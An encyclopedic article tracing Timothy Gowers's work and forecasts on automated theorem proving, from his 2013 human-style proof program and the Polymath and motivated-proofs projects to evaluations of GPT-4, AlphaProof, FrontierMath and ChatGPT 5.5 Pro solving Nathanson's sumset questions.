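# Timothy Gowers on AI, automated theorem proving and the future of mathematics

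## Up to 2021: an early forecast and a program that wrote proofs like a person

Sir Timothy Gowers is a British mathematician who has spent most of his career at the University of Cambridge. He started in the geometry of Banach spaces, which generalize three-dimensional space to any number of dimensions, often infinitely many, and allow many notions of distance. He later drifted towards combinatorics, where, as he explained in Numberphile's *Fame and Admiration* (2019), questions are quick to understand and hard to answer. He received the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, in 1998. Béla Bollobás, in *The Work of William Timothy Gowers*, credits his former student with solving several problems that went back to Stefan Banach in the 1930s, and with a far better bound in a theorem about arithmetic progressions, which are runs of evenly spaced numbers such as 5, 8, 11, 14.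 Gowers has held the Rouse Ball chair and a Royal Society Research Professorship at Cambridge, and by the time of G-Research's *An interview with Sir Timothy Gowers* (2023) he held the combinatorics chair at the Collège de France in Paris. He won a gold medal with full marks at the 1981 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest of six hard problems for school students. He told Numberphile that this sounds better than it was, since about twenty-five contestants got full marks that year.

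Gowers has also long been interested in how people come up with proofs and whether a computer could do the same. He has been forecasting since 2000 that computers will overtake people at it, and by 2013 he had helped create a program that wrote proofs.

### Proofs, and programs that look for them

A proof is an argument that starts from statements mathematicians already accept and reaches a new one, with each step following from what came before. Automatic theorem proving means getting a computer to find such arguments. A proof assistant, such as Lean or Coq, instead checks every step of a proof that a person supplies in a formal language. Translating a proof into such a language is called formalization, and it can take enormous labour. *Mathematical practice, crowdsourcing, and social machines* (Martin and Pease, 2013) describes how Georges Gonthier's team spent six years putting the 255-page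 proof of the odd-order theorem, a landmark of twentieth-century algebra, into Coq, where it came to about 170,000 lines. Gowers has mostly been concerned with finding proofs.

*A fully automatic problem solver with human-style output* (Ganesalingam and Gowers, 2013) traces two traditions in writing programs that find proofs. The human-oriented tradition, or human-style theorem proving, copies how mathematicians reason. It began with the Logic Theory Machine of 1956, for which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon studied their own behaviour while proving theorems and turned their habits into rules. The machine-oriented tradition uses the speed of computers to search through huge numbers of possible steps. It took over in the 1960s after J. A. Robinson published resolution, a single rule of inference that worked far better than earlier methods, although it required rewriting statements into a barely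 readable form and often produced proofs that nobody could follow. A few researchers, notably Woody Bledsoe in Texas and later Alan Bundy in Edinburgh, found resolution disappointing on problems that people find easy and went back to human methods.

The machine-oriented side had the most striking success. In 1996 William McCune's program EQP took eight days of computing to prove the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open for six decades. But Gowers judged the overall record poor. In an undated talk for Microsoft, *What are the prospects for automatic theorem proving?*, he noted that the best programs could not solve many problems that a fairly good undergraduate can. He thought the field had reached an impasse on some kinds of problem, and that the way out was to return to the human-oriented approach.

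### The forecast of 2000

Gowers first set out his expectations in an essay, *Rough Structure and Classification*, published in *Geometric and Functional Analysis* in 2000. Its section "Will Mathematics Exist in 2099?" contains an imagined dialogue between a mathematician and a computer. The mathematician asks whether any set containing a fixed proportion of the whole numbers up to a sufficiently large limit must include three that are evenly spaced. The computer says it must, because the gap can be zero. The mathematician impatiently rules that out, and the computer then suggests lines of attack and offers examples. The mathematician still directs the work, and the computer helps much as a well-read colleague would. The question comes from Gowers's own field, and Klaus Roth had answered it in 1953.

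By the end of the scenario, mathematicians merely learn to operate theorem-proving machines well and look for interesting uses for them, a skill that would "hardly be pure mathematics as we know it today". Gowers held to this view in the following years. Freiberger and Thomas (2015) report in *The future of proof* that he told a panel there was a good chance computers would replace human mathematicians by the end of the century. He added that computers able to prove results would also become good at choosing which results to prove, so they would not need human guidance either.

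An example from combinatorics may not generalize to other fields. Gowers has said that a newcomer can start on a combinatorics problem straight away, whereas algebraic number theory requires years of learning first. A computer that could take part competently in the dialogue might still be of little help in a subject that depends on a lot of earlier theory. However, there is little reason to expect a computer to be bad at absorbing a large literature.

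### Why he thought people's methods could be copied

Gowers was optimistic mainly because mathematicians search very little. A hard problem leads to smaller problems, each of which leads to more, and a program that explores every option at every level soon faces more possibilities than any computer can handle. This is known as combinatorial explosion. People find long proofs despite their slow brains and small working memories, so they must have ways of ruling out nearly everything without examining it. If someone could spell those ways out, a computer could use them. At the 2015 panel, Gowers asked the audience to think of a diligent student who is not especially bright. An experienced teacher can half imagine writing down how such a student would arrive at a proof, and a program that did the same would not be so different.

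Ganesalingam and Gowers use a small example from algebra to show what there is to learn. A group is a set whose elements one can multiply and invert. Suppose S is a subset of a group such that whenever x and y are in S, so is xy⁻¹. The task is to show that if b is in S then b⁻¹ is too. A program that Raymond Reiter devised in the 1970s looks for x and y in S with xy⁻¹ = b⁻¹. It first tries x = b and y = b, because b is the only element it has. That would require bb⁻¹ = b⁻¹, which the program tests in a small group and finds to be false. It then backtracks, which means it abandons the attempt and returns to an earlier point to try another. It next tries letting x be the identity element e, which works.

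A person would be unlikely to make the first guess. With only b available, the assumption about S can be used in just one way, which gives bb⁻¹ = e, so e is in S. Using the assumption again on e and b gives eb⁻¹ = b⁻¹, as required. This reasoning follows a general habit of applying a fact that looks essential and can be used in only one way, even before seeing how it will help. Reiter's program did almost as well without the habit on this problem. Ganesalingam and Gowers argue that anyone satisfied with that result will never discover the habit, and will lack it on harder problems, where it is needed.

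They also considered the objection that brute force might be enough for mathematics, since chess programs had used it to beat grandmasters and a search program had settled the Robbins conjecture. They replied that there are different kinds of proof. The Robbins proof is a string of rather arbitrary steps, with no sign along the way that the search is getting closer. Most proofs that people find have a story to them, in which someone identifies the main difficulty, guesses at an intermediate statement, sees why the guess fails and makes a better one. Such proofs are a tiny fraction of all possible proofs, and human methods are evidently good at finding them. This is a fair argument that human methods would help a computer, but it doesn't show that a computer needs them, and that difference is important to much of what happened later.

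### Polymath as a record of how people find proofs

Published papers leave out most of how mathematicians find proofs, so anyone who wants to copy the process has little evidence to work from. A project that Gowers started for other reasons supplied some. In 2009 he asked on his blog whether a large number of mathematicians could solve a problem together in public, and proposed that they look for a new and more elementary proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem. A special case of the theorem concerns noughts and crosses on a board three squares wide in a great many dimensions. If a player marks some fixed proportion of the squares, however small, then in enough dimensions the marked squares must include a complete line. Mathematicians already had a proof, but it used advanced methods from another field. Participants in what became known as the Polymath Project posted short comments as ideas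 occurred to them, including half-formed and mistaken ones. Within about two months they had a combinatorial proof.

The comments stayed online, including the dead ends. Martin and Pease compare reading a Polymath thread to seeing backstage, because a published paper shows only the finished work. In a thread from a later, smaller project on a single problem, they found that only 24% of the 174 comments went into developing the final proof. Another 33% were examples, and the rest included conjectures and friendly remarks. The comments outside the final proof matter a great deal to someone designing a theorem-proving program, because they show which ideas people tried, in what order, and why they gave up on them. The record is still incomplete, since people type only what seems worth typing. An idea that a mathematician dismisses in half a second leaves no trace, though such quick dismissals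 may be what keeps the search small.

### The program

In about 2010, Gowers began working on a program with Mohan Ganesalingam, a Cambridge computational linguist whose doctorate was on the language of mathematics. They spent three years designing it, mostly in a private blog that grew to over a million words, and then wrote the program in a few weeks at the start of 2013. Their rule was that the program should do nothing a good human mathematician would not do. They gave up large searches and heavy calculation, hoping this would force them to discover better techniques while the problems were still easy.

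The program keeps a list of hypotheses, which it may assume, and a list of targets, which it has to prove. It also has a small library of definitions and standard facts, which stands in for a mathematician's long-term memory. A user types the problem in a simple formal notation. For example, to ask for a proof that the inverse image of an open set under a continuous function is open, the user enters the hypotheses continuous(f) and open(U) and the target open(preimage(f,U)).

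From then on the program changes the lists one move at a time, always making the first move it can in a fixed order of priority. It stops when no targets remain or no move applies. This is the order in outline.

| Priority | Kind of move | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deletion | Drops a target it has proved, or a hypothesis that has served its purpose |
| 2 | Tidying | Puts statements in a handier form, such as splitting "P and Q" into two |
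| 3 | Applying | Draws consequences from hypotheses, works backwards from targets, expands definitions |
| 4 | Suspension | Postpones the choice of an object that the proof has to produce |
| 5 | Equality substitution | Replaces one of two equal things by the other |

Ganesalingam and Gowers based this order partly on watching themselves solve problems and partly on the principle that safe moves should come before dangerous ones. A move is safe if it is very likely to belong to the eventual proof. Splitting "P and Q" can do no harm. Expanding a definition is riskier, because the program cannot undo the expansion and may miss a simpler argument. Reasoning forwards from hypotheses ranks above reasoning backwards from targets, because psychologists have found that people prefer to reason forwards when it is safe. Some moves, such as deleting used hypotheses, had no effect on the program's performance,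 and that one was included because people do it.

The program never backtracks. Mathematicians do backtrack on hard problems, but Ganesalingam and Gowers did not know how to separate the kind of backtracking that people do from the kind they would never do. They postponed the question by restricting the program to what they called routine problems, which a good mathematician solves easily without backtracking. If the program could not solve such a problem without backtracking, that would mean they had missed something about how people think. The ban also means that when a problem is too hard, the program takes a few sensible steps and stops, whereas a program that searches might produce pages of rubbish.

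One of their examples shows how the moves work. In a space where d(x, y) is the distance between the points x and y, a set is open if for each x in the set there is a positive distance δ such that every point closer to x than δ is also in the set. The problem is to prove that if A and B are open, so is their intersection A ∩ B, the set of points that lie in both.

1. At the start there is nothing to deduce, so the program expands the target. It takes a point x in A ∩ B, and now has to find a δ such that every y with d(x, y) < δ lies in A ∩ B.
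2. It splits the hypothesis that x is in A ∩ B into two: x is in A, and x is in B.
3. Since A is open and x is in A, there is a distance η such that every point closer to x than η is in A. The program adds this and deletes the two statements it used. It does the same for B and gets a distance θ. (It has no way of noticing the symmetry and writing "similarly".)
4. It can deduce nothing more, so it suspends δ. It carries on as though it had chosen δ, while keeping a note that the choice must not depend on y. It assumes d(x, y) < δ, and the targets become that y is in A and that y is in B.
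5. Working backwards, it replaces these targets by d(x, y) < η and d(x, y) < θ. A library fact about inequalities then reduces them to δ ≤ η and δ ≤ θ.
6. The library has a standard solution for this: let δ be the smaller of η and θ. No targets remain.

The program turns this into prose in two simple steps. Each kind of move has a template, a sentence with gaps, which the program fills in and prints in the order in which it made the moves. The result is correct but clumsy. For example, the program states that x is in A and then gives "x is in A" as a reason in the next sentence. In a second pass, it removes repetition between neighbouring sentences and adds words like "then" and "therefore". Ganesalingam and Gowers made the program always produce the same text for the same proof, because otherwise they could have run it repeatedly and shown only the best results. As a side effect, nearly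 every proof ends with the words "we are done".

They also insisted that the text follow the steps the program actually took. Otherwise a program could find a proof by an enormous search and then print a tidy, human-looking argument, and readers couldn't tell from its tidiness how the program had worked.

The program could solve only elementary problems, mostly about distances, open and closed sets, limits and continuous functions, with a few about sets and functions in general. It could not argue by contradiction, handled equations only crudely, and could not construct the sequences that many first-year exercises require. When asked to show that the intersection of two subgroups is a subgroup, it strayed into pointless deductions. It usually failed on new problems because of some small technicality. Existing provers could already do everything it could, as its designers said at the outset.

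### The blog experiment

In the spring of 2013 the two men used Gowers's blog to test whether the program's proofs could pass for a person's. They took five problems it had solved, including the one about A ∩ B, the one about inverse images, and the fact that applying one continuous function after another gives a continuous function. They asked an undergraduate and a PhD student to write out proofs of the same five, without saying why. They then posted all fifteen proofs, three for each problem, in random order.

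In the first post, in March, Gowers asked readers to comment on the proofs and score them for clarity and style, without mentioning a computer. He held back all the replies until the end so that readers would not influence one another. Nobody suspected that a program had written any of the proofs, but readers did not much like the ones it had written. They complained that it avoided a standard shorthand, gave no indication of what remained to be proved, and laboured over choices such as the value of δ. They preferred the human versions on most of the problems, but were fairly hard on those too.

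In a second post, Gowers revealed that a program had written one proof in each set of three and asked readers to vote on which, with options to say they were certain, not certain or had no idea. Ganesalingam and Gowers report that roughly half of the voters picked out the program, and that slightly under half of those said they were certain. On the A ∩ B problem, which drew the most votes, 628 of 1,260 voters got it right, and 206 said they were certain that a proof by one of the two students was the computer's. The share of correct votes ranged from 43% to 61% across the five problems. Guessing at random would give 33%, so readers could tell to some extent, but not well.

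The voting was not well controlled. Partway through, a link on the front page of the technology site Hacker News brought in many new voters. Before then, 56% had been right on the A ∩ B problem, compared with 50% at the end. Nobody knows how many voters were mathematicians, who might have done better. But the program was also at a disadvantage, because many readers noticed that exactly one proof in every set ended with "we are done".

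The votes support the claim that, on easy problems, the program wrote proofs that did not obviously come from a machine. They are very little evidence of mathematical ability, since the program had already solved the problems. Ganesalingam and Gowers also concluded that the program could write such natural prose only because it reasoned much as people do. They had spent about ten days on the prose and three years on the reasoning, which supports their conclusion. But on a routine problem, the steps for finding the proof are nearly the same as the steps for writing it down. Human mathematics becomes hard when the two differ, because finding the proof then involves wrong turns and guesses that need repair, and the program had been designed to avoid these.

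In July 2017, Gowers returned to the hard problem of limiting search in a talk at the Isaac Newton Institute in Cambridge, *How do human mathematicians avoid big searches?* (2017). He went through a few problems of varying difficulty, asking at each point how people narrow the possibilities. He compared this to the work of George Pólya, whose books taught students how to approach problems, but Gowers ultimately wanted to teach computers. His forecast had also become bolder since 2015, when he had spoken of the end of the century. He now thought computers would probably surpass people at finding proofs "within a small number of decades". He still expected them to do so by learning what mathematicians do, and in 2022 he set up a team to work on this.

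## 2022 to 2025: a project on motivated proofs, and verdicts on ChatGPT and AlphaProof

In April 2022 Gowers received a grant from the Astera Institute, a private research foundation, to set up a group in Cambridge. The grant would fund up to three PhD students and two postdocs, initially for about three years. He described the plan in a blog post, *Announcing an automatic theorem proving project*, and at greater length in a 54-page manifesto, *How can it be feasible to find proofs?* The project took the same human-style approach as the program he and Ganesalingam had written in 2013. He now used a broader term for this approach, GOFAI ("good old-fashioned artificial intelligence").

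### The puzzle, and the ban on searches

The manifesto's title refers to the puzzle of how mathematicians regularly find long and complicated proofs when there is probably no practical general method for finding them. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether that program will eventually halt. It follows that no algorithm can take any mathematical statement and either produce a proof or correctly report that none exists, because applying it to statements of the form "program A halts" would solve Turing's problem. A computer could in theory search for proofs up to a certain length by trying every possibility, but this would take far too long. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, there is no practical method for this restricted problem either.

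Gowers thought the broad answer was that mathematicians look at only a tiny fraction of all possible statements, and that the proofs they find have much more structure than the formal definition of a proof requires. The project was to find out which features of these proofs let people find them in a reasonable time, and how people manage with so little backtracking. He therefore kept the 2013 program's rule against searches that a human mathematician would not make, even those small enough for a computer to finish.

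He accepted that machine learning had overtaken the old approach in many areas. Nobody can write down rules for telling a picture of a dog from a picture of a cat, for example, but a neural network can learn to do it. But he thought machine learning was still weak at reasoning, transferring an ability from one task to another, learning from a few examples, common sense, and anything that needs real understanding. In a note he later added to the post, he admitted that there had already been progress on some of these that he hadn't known about. Several teams were already applying machine learning to proofs, so another would have added less. He left room for combining the two approaches, with rules narrowing the options to a few and a trained model choosing among them. His first goal was a program that could help a first-year undergraduate and explain how it had come up with its proofs.

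Zhangir Azerbayev, a machine-learning researcher, published an objection on the same day, *Reflections on Timothy Gowers' Manifesto* (Azerbayev, 2022). He expected the study of how people find proofs to be very fruitful, but thought that a rule-based program built on it would almost certainly not reach human level. Researchers in vision, speech, language and board games had all written rules for a task, found cases the rules missed, added more rules and found more gaps. Machine learning had worked where this approach failed. Azerbayev suspected that such tasks need "illegible" algorithms, which are too complicated for a person to discover and write down. Playing Go well seems to need one, and he expected finding proofs to be harder than Go. He compared the project to linguistics, which explains a good deal about language but had not helped anyone build software that uses it well.

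Azerbayev also argued that if the human method were simple enough to write down, mathematics teachers would have found much of it by now. This is less convincing, because he says in the same essay that hardly anyone has studied the question. His argument from history is strong against the project as a route to a powerful prover, but weaker against its other aim of understanding how people find proofs. He agreed that a strong prover without that understanding would be unsatisfying.

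### What counts as a motivated proof

Much of the group's work came to focus on motivated proofs, which are presented so that the reader can see where each idea came from. The opposite is what Gowers calls a rabbit out of a hat, a step that appears from nowhere and turns out to do exactly what the proof needs. Suppose the problem is to solve x² − 46x + 525 = 0. Announcing that 21 and 25 work is correct and easy to check, but it doesn't show how anyone would find them. For a motivated solution, one can start from a kind of equation one already knows how to solve, (x + a)² = b, and look for the a and b that would turn it into the given one. Comparing the two gives a = −23 and b = 4, so x is 23 ± 2.

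In *Creating a database of motivated proofs* (September 2025), Gowers announced a plan to collect many such proofs and train AI systems on them. He did not want to only ask mathematicians how they had found their proofs, because people can forget within seconds where an idea came from, and they disagree about which ideas are obvious. They might also write too much about themselves and too little about what made the proof possible to find.

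His group instead defined a structured motivated proof as one that a person can generate by standard moves. At any moment the person is in a proof-discovery state, which consists of the questions they have asked, the results they have proved and the relations among them. It might include the fact that one question is a special case of another, or that a positive answer to the first would give a counterexample to the second. Each move leads from one state to the next. Some moves are ordinary steps of logic, and others have restrictions designed to keep out rabbits:

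- **Library extraction** brings in a known result, but only one that is obvious in the context.
- **Instantiation** chooses an object that the proof has to produce. The object must already appear in the state, or be extreme in some way, such as the smallest or simplest possible.
- **Asking a related question** means generalizing or trying a special case. Dropping a hypothesis is allowed, but replacing "twice differentiable" by some unexpected weaker condition is not.

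The difficulty is defining what counts as "obvious". Gowers had looked for a formal criterion in *What library reasoning is acceptable in a motivated proof?* (2022). He suggested that using a known result is motivated if the solver is looking for a particular feature and exactly one known result would supply it. He struggled to make this cover the Baire category theorem, a standard tool of analysis. Experienced mathematicians think of the theorem because they vaguely recognize the kind of problem they are facing.

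By 2025 he had instead adopted the rule of thumb that a result is obvious if it is one of the first things ChatGPT suggests in reply to a prompt that doesn't hint at it. For example, when Gowers told ChatGPT that he had a function f and wanted to prove that f(z) = 1 for some z, its second suggestion was the intermediate value theorem, which implies that a continuous function with values both below and above 1 must equal 1 somewhere. The rule is practical, but it relies on a language model for a judgement that the project had set out to explain. The standard also changes as models improve, since a stronger model may immediately suggest something that would surprise most mathematicians. Gowers foresaw that a rabbit could get in this way, and planned to have moderators check the entries.

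When the right object is not obvious, the solver can put off choosing it by letting a metavariable stand for it, as the 2013 program did. The solver then notes which properties the object would need.

Gowers also described a structured motivated proof as one that a person can produce in an interface without typing. The user may select expressions, click buttons, choose from short menus, and accept or reject obvious suggestions. Anything new in the proof therefore has to come from something already there.

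A small example shows the effect. Given a positive number ε, the problem is to find a positive δ such that |3x| < ε whenever |x| < δ. A textbook might begin "let δ = ε/3" and then check that it works. Someone who can't type ε/3 has to generate it:

1. Leave δ open, as a metavariable. It may depend on ε but not on x.
2. Assume that |x| < δ. The target is now |3x| < ε.
3. Since |3x| is 3|x|, the assumption gives |3x| < 3δ.
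4. The target therefore follows if 3δ ≤ ε. Note this down as a condition on δ.
5. All that remains is to find a positive δ with 3δ ≤ ε. Dividing by 3 gives δ ≤ ε/3, and the largest δ that satisfies this is ε/3.

The finished proof is the same as the textbook's, but the choice of δ now comes last and has a reason.

The AI for Math Fund chose the group's proposal for the database as one of 29 to fund. Gowers set an initial target of around 1,000 entries within two years, which he called quite ambitious, and considered offering prizes for motivating especially mysterious proofs. The prototype at that point could handle only one simple proof state and could not explore a special case separately. A language model carried out the moves, with the user checking for mistakes. He hoped to have an interface ready by the end of 2025. On 31 March 2026, in *Towards a database of motivated proofs*, Gowers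 (2026) demonstrated a working prototype built mainly by Anand Tadipatri, a member of his group. He called it very preliminary and said it still lacked many of the features it would need.

### What a proof assistant adds

Proof assistants address a different problem, and Gowers's own research provided a good example of their usefulness. In November 2023 he, Ben Green, Freddie Manners and Terence Tao released a proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, a central problem in additive combinatorics, for strings of zeros and ones. Two such strings are added place by place, with 1 + 1 = 0. If a set A of strings of the same length is a subgroup, which means that adding two members always gives another member, then there are no more sums of two members than there are members. They proved that if there are at most K times as many sums as members, then A can be covered by at most 2K¹² shifted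 copies of some subgroup no larger than A. So a set that behaves a little like a subgroup must be closely related to a real one. Earlier bounds grew faster than any fixed power of K.

Tao then organized a project to formalize the proof in Lean. The participants wrote a blueprint that divided the argument into small lemmas and showed how they depended on one another. Volunteers formalized the lemmas separately. Nobody had to understand the whole proof or trust a stranger's work, because Lean checked every piece. They finished in about three weeks. Gonthier's team had needed six years for the odd-order theorem, although that proof was far longer.

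Gowers values this sort of certainty. In 2022 he praised the formalization of Dustin Clausen and Peter Scholze's lemma, whose proof was so complicated that they could not feel fully confident in it. He also hoped that his project could use Lean's large library of results and, in return, contribute code that automated some of the routine steps of formalization. But he did not think his programs had to produce formal proofs.

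A proof assistant does not explain where an idea came from. To show that some object exists, a Lean user usually types one in, and Lean accepts any correct choice, however mysterious. The group's interface forbids such unexplained choices, so some of the group's moves are difficult to implement in Lean, though its members have been working on an interface that combines the two. Gowers also considered having an AI system translate the platform's output into Lean, which would let mathematicians look for proofs on a computer and get formal versions of them without learning a formal language.

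### GPT-4 in 2023

While the group worked on its moves, Gowers was also trying out language models. He helped develop CheckMate, a platform on which people talk to a model and rate each of its replies. Collins, Jiang and colleagues (2023) used it in *Evaluating Language Models for Mathematics through Interactions* to compare InstructGPT, ChatGPT and GPT-4 as assistants for proving undergraduate theorems. Volunteers ranging from undergraduates to professors chose among 54 problems in six subjects. They worked on a different problem with each model, without knowing which model it was, and scored every reply from 0 to 6 for correctness and for helpfulness. The study received 25 entries containing 261 exchanges, though some entries may have come from the same person.

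GPT-4 was the most popular. Correctness and helpfulness were strongly correlated, at 0.83, but the main finding was that a reply could have one without the other. A reply full of errors might still contain the outline of a correct proof, while a correct one might be too long-winded to be much use. More worryingly, some people who had doubted that they could solve a problem themselves then rated a wrong answer as completely correct. The sample is too small for precise comparisons between the models, but even a few such mistaken ratings are a useful warning.

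Gowers was also one of three experts who tested GPT-4 more freely. He found it bad at calculation. It tended to ignore facts that did not fit its main conclusion, even ones stated earlier in the same answer, and to invent facts that did fit. It was also tediously thorough. When he asked for a network of eight points in which each point has exactly three neighbours, it would typically list all the points and links, then confirm point by point that each had three neighbours.

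He was most interested in how GPT-4 constructed examples. A mathematician would first work out what the example must look like, but GPT-4 usually gave an example straight away and then justified it. If the example was wrong, the justification had flaws very obvious to a trained mathematician. Asking it to describe a strategy first helped only somewhat. Gowers noted that mathematical papers also present the example first and the verification second. He thought this resemblance supported the "stochastic parrot" view, that language models recombine text they have seen without understanding it. But he found that GPT-4 answered some questions too well for that view to be easy to believe. For example, it was very competent at differentiating functions, which suggested at least some ability to generalize.

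### AlphaProof at the 2024 Olympiad

In July 2024 two systems from Google DeepMind attempted that year's IMO problems. Gowers marked their solutions with Joseph Myers, who had chaired the committee that selected the problems. Google DeepMind, in *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), reported full marks on four of the six problems, for 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds, and AlphaProof solved two problems in algebra and one in number theory, including one that only five contestants solved. AlphaProof solved neither of the two combinatorics problems, although combinatorics was the subject in which Gowers had imagined a computer being helpful in 2000.

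AlphaProof combines a language model with the learning method that DeepMind had used for chess and Go. Another model first translated about a million problems into Lean. AlphaProof then searched for proofs or disproofs, Lean checked them, and AlphaProof trained on the successful ones to prepare for harder problems. During the contest, it kept training on variations of the IMO problems until it had full solutions. AlphaProof's approach is close to the opposite of Gowers's, since it relied on large searches and its designers did not build in an account of how people think.

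Gowers was impressed, and said one of the program's constructions was "well beyond what I thought was state of the art". Axios' *Google DeepMind AI becoming a math whiz* (2024) quotes him calling the result "a significant jump from what was previously possible". He was surprised that the program could sometimes find the clever idea that unlocks a problem, which he called a "magic key", and said that understanding how it did this would take further research.

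In a thread on X reported by Scientific American, Gowers noted that only around 60 students had scored higher. He attached two qualifications to the result. First, contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours, whereas AlphaProof needed up to three days for some problems. He thought the students would also have done better with that much time. Second, people had translated the problems into Lean by hand before the systems started, although the systems had done the essential mathematics themselves. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* describes how Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached gold-medal standard the following summer. Google's model worked from the official wording within the contest's time limit.

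### FrontierMath in November 2024

The research organization Epoch AI wanted a test that models could not pass so easily. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) introduced hundreds of new problems that typically take specialists hours or days. Each has a definite answer that a computer can check and that is very unlikely to be guessed. None of the six models tested solved more than 2% of the problems. Gowers, who had looked at some of them, said that they were mostly outside his area, that he had no idea how to solve them, and that they seemed to be "at a different level of difficulty from IMO problems".

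He was right about the difficulty, but models soon overcame it. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that its new model had scored 98% on Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark. Those problems all had known answers, however, so a high score does not necessarily show an ability to do research. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested five systems on 68 problems from the collection associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all still open in August 2026. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and the other four systems solved none.

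### The plateau forecast of 2025

By 2025 these results had made Gowers less sure of the case for copying human methods. He still thought the approach worth serious effort, but in an undated talk at the Isaac Newton Institute, *What role is there, if any, for human-oriented automatic theorem proving today?*, he said he would argue for it "more tentatively". In May 2025 he gave another talk, *Why are LLMs not Better at Finding Proofs?*, and he answered that question in full in his post on the database that September. He wrote that language models were remarkably good at mathematics compared with what he had expected three years earlier. But he thought that current methods would plateau before reaching research mathematics, and this forecast proved wrong within a year.

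His argument develops what he had noticed in GPT-4. It has five premises, which one can test separately:

1. **Published proofs leave out most of the thinking behind them.** Anyone can check this by comparing papers with the Polymath threads.
2. **Models trained on these proofs learn to guess and check.** They propose an object, see whether it works, and if not try another. If so, a model that is stuck should produce unexplained objects with faulty justifications, and should learn little from one failed guess before making the next.
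3. **Guess and check works only when the object is of a familiar kind.** Gowers had often seen models find objects with very restrictive properties, but he had the impression that they were using techniques they had seen before. Problems that need an unfamiliar construction should therefore be much harder for them than other problems.
4. **Research problems are not like that.** Almost by definition, they are problems that experts in the area do not find straightforward.
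5. **Reinforcement learning does not make up for what is missing.** A system such as AlphaProof learns from its own attempts as well as from human writing. Gowers thought that much of his argument applied to these systems too, for slightly different reasons.

The first premise is hard to dispute, and his own tests had given the second some support. The fifth is much weaker, and the forecast depends on it. A system that makes millions of attempts and finds out which ones succeed could learn from its own failed guesses how to improve a guess, even if every published proof left that process out.

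The proposed remedy is also uncertain. A thousand motivated proofs are very little text compared with what a language model is trained on, so the model would have to learn habits from them that carry over to much other mathematics. Gowers acknowledged that getting models to unlearn guess and check might be difficult, but thought it could be done.

He added that models would probably sometimes spot relatively easy arguments that the experts had missed, but he would not count this as a real ability to do research. This exception is reasonable, but it makes the forecast harder to refute, because almost any proof can look easy once someone has found it. To test the forecast fairly, experts would have to record how difficult they think a problem is before a model attempts it.

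## Late 2025 to autumn 2026: language models prove new results

The first reports of language models solving research problems were easy to dismiss. CMS Notes' *After Leiden* (2026) describes how OpenAI executives announced that their system had solved ten Erdős problems, then withdrew the claim within days because the system had mostly rediscovered known results. By the spring of 2026, mathematicians who followed the subject closely were telling Gowers that if a problem had an easy argument that people had missed, a model now had a good chance of finding it. When a model's argument looked clever, it often turned out to have precedents, though Gowers pointed out that much good human mathematics also combines existing ideas. He had also been using models in his own research, and found that they made useful contributions but did not have "game-changing ideas".

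He raised this assessment in May, after ChatGPT 5.5 Pro produced what he called PhD-level research in about an hour. He described the experiment in a blog post, *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro*. OpenAI had given him free access to the model. In a later post, *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026), he wrote that he has contacts in the company's mathematics group and sometimes gets its models a few days early, but that OpenAI has never paid him.

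### Nathanson's question

Gowers took his problems from a paper by the number theorist Mel Nathanson. Papers that introduce a new quantity tend to raise more questions than their authors have time to think about, so Gowers expected some of Nathanson's to be fairly easy. They were therefore an easier test than a famous problem that many people had tried.

The sumset of a set A of whole numbers, written A + A, consists of every sum of two elements of A, including an element added to itself. If A has k elements, the sumset has at least 2k − 1 elements and at most k(k + 1)/2. Evenly spaced numbers give the minimum, because so many of their sums coincide. A Sidon set gives the maximum, because no two of its sums coincide except by swapping the order. Every size in between also occurs. These sets show it for k = 4:

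| Set A | Elements of A + A | Size |
|---|---|---|
| {0, 1, 2, 3} | 0 to 6 | 7 |
| {0, 1, 2, 4} | 0 to 6, and 8 | 8 |
| {0, 1, 3, 4} | 0 to 8 | 9 |
| {0, 1, 4, 6} | 0, 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10, 12 | 10 |

Nathanson had proved that one can get every possible size with the numbers in A no larger than 2^k − 1, and he asked whether a smaller bound would do. For k = 4 his bound is 15, but the sets in the table contain no number larger than 6.

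ChatGPT took 17 minutes and 5 seconds to find a bound that grows like k². Its construction, like Nathanson's, combines a Sidon set, which has many sums, with a run of evenly spaced numbers, which has few. Varying the proportions, and sometimes adding one more point near the run, gives all the sizes in between. Nathanson argued by induction, but Gowers thought the proof in effect used the Sidon set 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, which is why the bound doubles with each new element. ChatGPT used one of the much denser Sidon sets that mathematicians have long known about, whose largest element is only about k². For twenty elements, Nathanson's bound of 2^k − 1 is more than a million, while k² is 400.

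This is the best possible up to a constant factor, because a Sidon set of k numbers has k(k + 1)/2 different sums, which all have to fit between zero and twice its largest element. Using a denser Sidon set is an obvious idea once someone has described Nathanson's proof in this way, but Gowers could not tell whether ChatGPT had found it like that. ChatGPT also solved the version that allows only sums of two different elements.

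### From an exponential bound to a polynomial one

Gowers then asked about sums of h elements, for any fixed h. This is harder because some sizes never occur. For example, a set of three numbers can have 7, 9 or 10 different threefold sums, but not 8. Isaac Rajagopal, a student at MIT, had worked out exactly which sizes occur when k is large enough compared with h. According to the journal's introduction to his paper, *Possible Sizes of Sumsets*, his constructions also show that the numbers in the set need not grow faster than exponentially in k. Nathanson had already proved this by another method.

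ChatGPT's task was to tighten Rajagopal's argument, and Gowers was not optimistic. This is what happened:

| Request | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Improve the exponential bound | 16 min 41 s | A bound exponential in k^α, for any α above 1/2 |
| Write it as a preprint | 47 min 39 s | A paper that Rajagopal thought looked correct |
| Try for a polynomial bound | 13 min 33 s | A hopeful outline, with a couple of technical statements to check |
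| Check those statements | 9 min 12 s | The missing checks |
| Write it as a preprint | 31 min 40 s | A paper that Rajagopal called almost certainly correct |

The model ran for just under two hours in total. The final bound is polynomial, meaning that for each h it grows no faster than some fixed power of k.

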